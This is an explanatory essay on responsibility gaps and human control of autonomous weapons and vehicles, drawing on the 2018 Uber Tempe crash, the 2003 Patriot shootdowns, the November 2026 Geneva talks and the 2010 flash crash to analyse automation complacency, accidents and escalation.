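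Johnson and Verdicchio also reject the gap. They say that the designers who gave AIBO, a robot dog, the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Their argument is convincing in this case, since anyone can foresee that a running machine might hit a child, but less convincing for failures that seem obvious only afterwards.

Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The robot might be just as likely to kill the wrong people after someone had accepted responsibility for it.

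### Being responsible and being able to prevent

One can believe that somebody is always responsible and still think that the machine is a source of risk. Anyone who rejects the responsibility gap by accusing the deployer of negligence is almost committed to thinking so. Letting a learner drive alone is negligent because learners crash. If nearly autonomous weapons never killed the wrong people, it would be hard to see why deploying them was negligent.

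Simpson and Müller explain how responsibility, blame and the power to prevent harm do not always occur together. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, but if it collapses in a flood that happens once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame. The engineers could have prevented the deaths in the flood by building a stronger bridge, but they were not at fault, because the money would have done more good elsewhere.

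A company can be responsible for harm without being blameworthy if the product that causes it is worth having overall. Suppose a malaria drug causes hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. The company that sells it is responsible for that harm and may owe compensation, but the only way it can be sure of protecting every patient is to stop selling the drug, which would expose others to malaria.

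For the same reason, Simpson and Müller think that robots could kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. In their example, it might be permissible to deploy robots that attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, but only if the robots put civilians at less risk than a wholly human army would, and the risk is as low as the technology allows. They compare such robots to a dam that a council builds with good intentions, to protect a valley from floods, but that might itself collapse and drown the villagers. The villagers still gain if a collapse is less likely to kill them than the floods were.

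Simpson and Müller also care about who bears the risk. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 40. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy, even though fewer people would be expected to die, because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. To make these comparisons for a weapon, we need to know how often it errs and whom it hits, and we can't learn either from knowing whom to blame.

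Matthias comes close to this point in a footnote, where he remarks that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its lifts perform within 1 per cent of their best. He says that this does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible. He may be right about responsibility for a single error, but we need such a figure to judge risk, and a manufacturer can use it to decide whether to sell the lifts at all. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer could be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

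Controllers can therefore often prevent harm by not deploying a machine, even if they could not prevent it once the machine was running. This supports the fourth step of the argument, since the remedy depends on people's decisions. But attention to the machine is not a distraction, because people need to know how it fails to decide well whether to deploy it. If nobody has tested it in conditions like those it will meet, they may not even know how often it fails. The fact that they chose to deploy it doesn't show that they could have known.

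The law can still make people more careful by holding them responsible for harms they could not individually prevent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a proposal to make commanders strictly liable, or liable even without fault, for improper harm by robots they order into use. Commanders might then use the robots more judiciously. However, the threat works only to the extent that they can tell safe uses from dangerous ones. A careful officer may also suffer for an error nobody could have foreseen, which worried Sparrow.

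### How talk of rogue machines can excuse people

Robillard and his allies are right that blaming a machine can be convenient for those who deployed it. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because blame may then pass from the company to the model. They treat agency as something people attribute to one another and to machines, not as a quantity a model can have more or less of. The incentive doesn't depend on that theory, since a company whose product has harmed someone would rather discuss the product's mysterious behaviour than its own decision to sell it.

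The Gradient describes an experiment that shows how readily people hold a robot accountable. Participants had to find seven items in a room, and a robot called Robovie judged the game. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of participants thought Robovie was at least somewhat accountable, while none thought the same of a vending machine. The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, although 71 per cent of participants believed that it was operating entirely on its own. Many participants therefore held a robot accountable for what the people behind it had done. The Gradient doesn't report whether they would have blamed its makers any less, so the experiment doesn't show that blaming a robot draws blame away from people.

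The same worry came up in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed its letter. Three days later, the researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, replied in a statement published by the research institute DAIR (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from those harms. Their examples were exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' output.

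These harms result mostly from the pursuit of profit, and few of them require malice. The statement also says that companies should be responsible for making their tools safe to use, which would be unnecessary if the tools were dangerous only in malicious hands. The statement is a strong argument for holding companies to account, and it is compatible with believing that their products can cause unintended harm.

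Even Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

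## What human control can and cannot prevent

People can always prevent an autonomous system's mistakes by leaving it switched off. Once they switch it on, what they can prevent depends on the job they leave for a person while it runs. There are three common arrangements:

- *Approval ("in the loop").* The system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree.
- *Supervision ("on the loop").* The system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in.
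- *Activation ("out of the loop").* A person starts the system and has no further part in what it does.

Forms of human control differ most when the person does nothing. If the person falls asleep, strikes stop when each one needs their approval but continue when their role is to supervise. A person who only activates a weapon can still choose where and when to use it and how long it runs, but has to make those choices before knowing what the weapon will encounter.

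A human controller can prevent a mistake only if five conditions hold. The controller needs information about what the system is doing and what is around it, enough understanding of the system to recognise an error, time to respond, the authority to overrule the machine, and a working means of stopping it. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. A drone operator who sees a mistake can do nothing about it if the enemy has jammed the radio. An officer who has to justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, may lack authority in practice. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

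Commanders may rush the person approving strikes, even if the machine has to wait for approval. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten people working around the clock would have about 14 minutes. Planners can prepare many targets in advance, so these figures don't show how long anyone took. They do show that the time available for each target depends on the number of approvers and targets.

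### The crash in Tempe

In a well-documented failure of human supervision, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel of the modified Volvo to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

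| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown, static object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
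| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |

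The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training prepared drivers for them.

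The designers had also limited the car's braking. They worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. The car would then brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would only slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the crash less severe.

Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed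 that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

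### Counting the seconds

A driver can avoid a collision by braking only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to act ≤ (D − v²/2a) / v

where D is the distance to the pedestrian, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. The term v²/2a is the distance that the car needs to stop, and the right-hand side is how long it can keep going before the driver has to brake.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. It was travelling at 20 metres per second and, according to police tests, could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so it needed about 22 metres to stop. That left a driver about 2.6 seconds to notice Herzberg, judge the danger and reach full braking. The NTSB's more cautious estimate is 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts the whole time the car takes to stop, even though a braking car also takes longer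 to reach the pedestrian. Because a driver might have spotted Herzberg before the end of the curve, the NTSB concludes that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

A driver who relies on a warning has much less time to prevent a collision. When Uber's software predicted the collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, full braking had to start within about a tenth of a second to prevent it. The software sounded the alert a second later, when braking could no longer prevent the collision. In Volvo's simulation, the disabled warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the driver about 1.3 seconds to react.

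Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to disengage. That was not an emergency, so she may not have hurried. But if she had taken as long to respond to Volvo's warning, only the automatic braking could have saved Herzberg. Uber relied on a human supervisor to handle emergencies like this one, which she could prevent only if she was already watching the road.

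### Why supervisors stop watching

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a machine that usually works *automation complacency*. A complacent supervisor may never look at the machine's output, whereas an operator with the closely related automation bias trusts it too readily. The NTSB summarizes the research as showing that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. It cites studies that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and it had itself investigated three accidents, the grounding of a passenger ship and two Tesla crashes, in which people relied too much on automation.

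Complacency is milder when the task is simple and worse when the machine rarely fails, which can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable machine. The number of accidents is the number of failures multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. In a made-up example, a car makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 trips and its driver misses 10 per cent of them, which causes 10 accidents. Engineers then reduce the errors to 20, but the driver sees errors so rarely that he now misses 60 per cent of them, which causes 12 accidents. If the engineers reduce the errors to fewer than 10, the new car is safer than the old one even if the driver misses them all. Supervision may therefore be least dependable for machines that are reliable enough for people to trust but still fail too often to run unsupervised.

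Vasquez had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Uber had made her job harder about five months before the crash, when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded events on the road, but had also helped watch it, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention. Uber had installed driver-facing cameras, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, the company made changes it could have made beforehand. It brought back the second person, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and added a camera system that alerts drivers when they look away for several seconds.

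The same problem may affect people who approve targets. An analyst who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct has less reason to check the next one carefully. The evidence from cars and control rooms does not show how often this happens in war, where the stakes may keep people alert. However, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while crews were supervising them.

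### The person nearest the machine

Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Fortune (2019) reported, and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

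*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names what may have happened here. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility for the whole system's failure, whether by accident or by design. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in industry, notes that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

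Elish's idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had the authority to brake and a working brake pedal, and she would probably have had enough time if she had been watching the road. Drivers know that they must not watch television, and it would be odd to excuse her entirely because paying attention is difficult. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and Vasquez could not change these. Elish's idea applies more fully to a supervisor who gets an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and could not have seen the danger earlier. That person has no real control, but an accident report could still truthfully state that a human was supervising.

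This affects safety as well as fairness. If a company can satisfy the law by putting someone behind the wheel, it has less reason to pay for a second crew member or better brakes. Punishing Vasquez may make other safety drivers more careful, but it doesn't fix software that loses track of pedestrians.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want to rule out this kind of nominal control. They ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that people understand a weapon's use of force, direct it and can stop it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. It points out that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet on its predictable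 path, may do something its user did not expect. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, thinks such weapons cannot understand context as people do and are very likely to misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

The standard of "meaningful" human control may be too vague, because governments can all endorse it without agreeing on how many seconds or what information an operator needs. One army could accept a click every 86 seconds, while another could require an hour's study of each target. The standard may also be too strict. A ship's crew has only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile and might die if the gun had to wait for someone's approval. Supporters can answer that the crew controls the gun by deciding when to turn it on, against missiles only and where no airliners are flying. This is reasonable, but control then consists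 mostly of predicting correctly what the weapon will do, and the crew can predict that only as well as the testing allows.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing which targets to hit, but thinks people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes him and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09. When the White House ordered an update to that policy in June 2026, it still required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

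An officer may exercise "appropriate" judgment without approving each target, by deciding that a tested weapon suits a certain battlefield and then only activating it. This flexibility allows for the ship's gun, but it also means we cannot tell from the policy alone how much control a person will have in a given attack.

American military plans are moving from human approval towards human supervision. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that expects systems in which a human initiates actions to give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter gives speed as a reason and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges that relying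 on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes future systems. But if the Pentagon makes the change, the person will have the job that Vasquez had, and an attack will be able to go ahead even when that person isn't paying attention.

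In early 2026, according to AP, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted a contract that barred the military from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued.

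The two sides disagreed about which controller should decide how the model is used. A designer may know best how often its model fails, and can refuse to supply it for work it does badly. But a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and may not want a private company to decide which lawful operations it can carry out. Neither point establishes whether the model would be safe in a weapon, which requires testing it in the conditions where it would be used.

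### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments tried to agree on international rules in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, relaying Reuters). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate,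 arguing that otherwise the talks would keep stalling while armies deployed the weapons.

Russia led the opposition. On the first day, it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. The United States still opposed binding rules and proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft. Israel also opposed binding rules. News reports conflict about France and Germany. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

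Some governments argued that the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It already obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Supporters of a treaty replied that these weapons raise new problems, and the ICRC has warned that people cannot easily obey such rules with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. This objection is strongest for weapons that a person only activates, since that person must judge the danger to civilians before knowing which target the weapon will attack.

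Any rule about human control would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles but may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone whether somebody approved its last attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners say armies have already used drones that strike targets on their own, while experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use.

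The delegates reached a compromise on Saturday 21 November. A group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons and will then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and urged states to find a way to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had already suggested moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a single country cannot block a vote. Governments went outside the convention to ban cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made in the General Assembly could set a standard for the countries that join, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless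 they signed it.

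## Accidents and escalation with autonomous weapons

The Red Cross warned in Geneva that people cannot reliably predict what an autonomous weapon will do. That warning is partly about accidents. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts a failure as an accident if it harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms intended targets at the wrong time or place. It would therefore be an accident if a weapon killed enemy soldiers an hour after a ceasefire, even though they are the kind of target it was built to hit.

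### Why complex weapons fail

Scharre bases his account of these accidents on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and when the system is also tightly coupled, each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

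The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Then a safety valve opened to release pressure but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was simple, but nobody had prepared for the combination, and the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the stuck one.

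Testing does not remove every error from complex software. Programmers typically make 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing can reduce that to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would do no harm, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances to find those that would. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. The engineers knew about the date line but had not found the fault through testing.

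An enemy can make accidents more likely by jamming a weapon, sending it false data or learning to exploit patterns in its behavior. UNIDIR adds that armies have reasons to sacrifice safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and may not want it to be too predictable because the enemy could then predict it too. Backup systems are an imperfect solution because they add parts that can interact, make the whole system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. At Three Mile Island, for example, the valve that stuck open was a safety device.

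Perrow's critics reply that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and over the next forty years it lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that every army could hold all its autonomous weapons to that standard. But the Navy's record does show that accidents can be rare even if they are inevitable. Any possible accident will happen eventually given enough chances, so we still need to know how often accidents happen and how bad they are.

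### How much damage one fault can do

Scharre compares several weapons that could use the same sensor and software to attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for one, so a software fault has over thirty times as long to lead it to the wrong target. Either weapon can hit only one target, but an autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

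He calls the harm that a faulty system can do before anyone corrects it its "damage potential". A simplified version for a group of drones is

wrong attacks = N × min(M, r × t)

where N is the number of identical drones with the fault, M is the number of missiles that each one carries, r is the number of wrong targets that each attacks per hour, and t is the number of hours before someone stops it. The term "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. A drone's reach affects r, because a drone that searches twice as much ground will find about twice as many objects to mistake for targets, provided that it can fire fast enough.

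Suppose a fault makes drones mistake civilian radio masts for enemy radars. Each drone carries eight missiles and attacks six masts an hour.

| Time before someone stops the drones | Wrong attacks by one drone | Wrong attacks by 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 150 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 300 |
| Nobody stops them | 8 | 400 |

Designers partly decide which row applies, because they choose what a drone does when it loses its radio link. It could attack only targets a person had already approved, or it could keep searching for new ones.

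If 50 people had to approve the attacks, some of them would probably recognise a radio mast. Scharre argues that human variety protects armies because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. However, engineers can correct identical software everywhere at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers. They can do this only after someone has noticed the fault, and only if the drones can still receive the correction.

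The table shows the damage from one fault. Autonomous drones may fail less often, so it doesn't show which kind of drone is safer overall. Suppose each mistake destroys 400 masts if the drones are autonomous and one if they need approval. If the drones needing approval made mistakes 100 times as often, the autonomous drones would still destroy four times as many masts on average. If they made mistakes 1,000 times as often, the autonomous drones would be safer. Scharre's argument is therefore a reason to demand much greater reliability from autonomous weapons, and only testing can show whether they achieve it.

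### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer identifies incoming aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a long series of safeguards failed. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

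The Tornado should have identified itself by answering a coded radio signal, but its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The Patriot battery could have tried a second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had poor information about other aircraft.

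The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

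A person approved the launch, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon here. But that person relied on the machine's mistaken identification, a clear case of automation bias. The people involved did not want to kill the two British airmen, and they could have prevented the deaths at almost every stage by writing a narrower description, loading the code or planning a different route for the aircraft.

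On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts conflict on whether anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. In Scharre's account, the computer displayed a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. The battery fired, and its missile may have hit the F/A-18 by chance.

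According to Central Command, people decided to fire, whereas Scharre says the machine fired after a person had unwittingly given it permission. The pilot's death was an accident in both accounts, but only in Scharre's was the weapon operating autonomously.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But they were operating among many friendly aircraft, which flew 41,000 missions. The Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control.

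The same machine can suit one war and not another, even if its accuracy doesn't change, because the share of its alarms that are false depends on how many real missiles there are. If a Patriot detected every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such mistakes in 41,000 flights. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false in a war with nine real missiles, but fewer than one in 200 in a war with 900. The crew would have far more reason to trust an alarm in the second war.

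This also explains why people describe the Patriot's record so differently. In two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, it shot down a friendly aircraft, which is a terrible rate for decisions to fire. But Patriots had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so the risk to a pilot on any one flight was small.

Scharre believes that a fully autonomous Patriot might have killed many more people, because it could have kept repeating the mistake that destroyed the Tornado, whereas commanders put the batteries on standby after that shootdown. His argument is plausible, although the precaution did not prevent White's death less than two weeks later.

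A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, after mistaking one of them for an incoming missile (The Washington Times, 2025). The ship destroyed one F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), but nobody died. It is unclear how much the ship's automation contributed.

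### Human error, broken parts and uncertain autonomy

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought the airliner was a fighter diving towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. Under stress and expecting an attack, the crew had misread or misreported the data.

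In the Vincennes case, a machine that fired only at descending aircraft might have saved 290 lives. The same rule would not have saved the Tornado, which the Patriot mistook for a missile because it was descending. The designers of the Vincennes's displays also bear some blame, since the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing.

People often cite an accident in South Africa as an early case of a robot killing soldiers. In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of friendly positions before the soldiers there could escape, killing nine and injuring 14. Early reports suspected the software, but the defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure involving a broken pin. If the ministry was right, the gun was more like a runaway machine gun than a weapon that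 selected the wrong target.

The well-known use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya is limited evidence of accidents with autonomous weapons. The United Nations report did not establish that a drone had killed a particular person after choosing the target itself. Even if one did, its victims may have been the retreating fighters its users wanted to hit, in which case the autonomous killing wouldn't show that the drone had made a mistake.

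More recent failures have mostly damaged equipment. Reuters reported that during a U.S. Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the Navy's setbacks to both software failures and human error. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software stopped working during another exercise in 2025, and that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the company's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed or missed their targets. Anduril regards such failures as a normal part of development.

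The reports about Ukraine do not show how autonomous the drones were when they failed, and Russian jamming can also bring down a remotely piloted drone. A failed boat that stops dead is also much less dangerous than one that keeps attacking. The public record contains few confirmed deaths from weapons that chose the wrong target by themselves. This could mean that such weapons are safe, that armies have used few of them, or that armies do not publish their mistakes.

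### When neither machine malfunctions

Two machines can cause harm together even if each works as its designers intended. For example, two countries' drones might patrol the same border. The first points its targeting radar at any aircraft that comes within ten kilometres, as a precaution. The second fires at anything that points a targeting radar at it, in self-defence. Each rule might pass all of its own army's tests, but the first time the drones meet, the second will shoot down the first.

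Something similar happened between two American systems the day after the Tornado was destroyed. A Patriot battery's radar locked onto an F-16 fighter, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired, destroying the radar but killing nobody. A person decided to fire, but he was responding to a machine as he was supposed to respond to a threat.

The best-documented case of machines triggering one another comes from the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. According to the official account, published later that year by the two American agencies that regulate these markets, a large investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

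High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This resale increased the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster even though there were few real buyers. Prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

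The selling program did what its user had told it to do, and the traders' programs were protecting them from losses. But as Scharre notes, researchers disputed the official account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market by exploiting other people's algorithms. He later pleaded guilty. Because his conduct may have helped create the conditions for the crash, the crash is an imperfect example of harm without malice. It better illustrates how much interacting programs can magnify an initial disturbance.

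Scharre fears what UNIDIR calls a "flash war". If two countries' weapons respond to each other within seconds, they could turn a misunderstanding into a battle before any leader hears of it. He considers drones particularly risky in a crisis because an army can send them on patrol before it has decided to fight. Launching a Harpy loitering munition is already a decision to use force, but an armed autonomous drone on patrol may make that decision by itself. Even an attack on a lawful target could start a war that nobody wanted.

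Stock exchanges also have safeguards that armies lack. After the flash crash, regulators extended the use of circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, these breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Nobody can pause a war in the same way, and rival armies are unlikely to show each other their software in advance.

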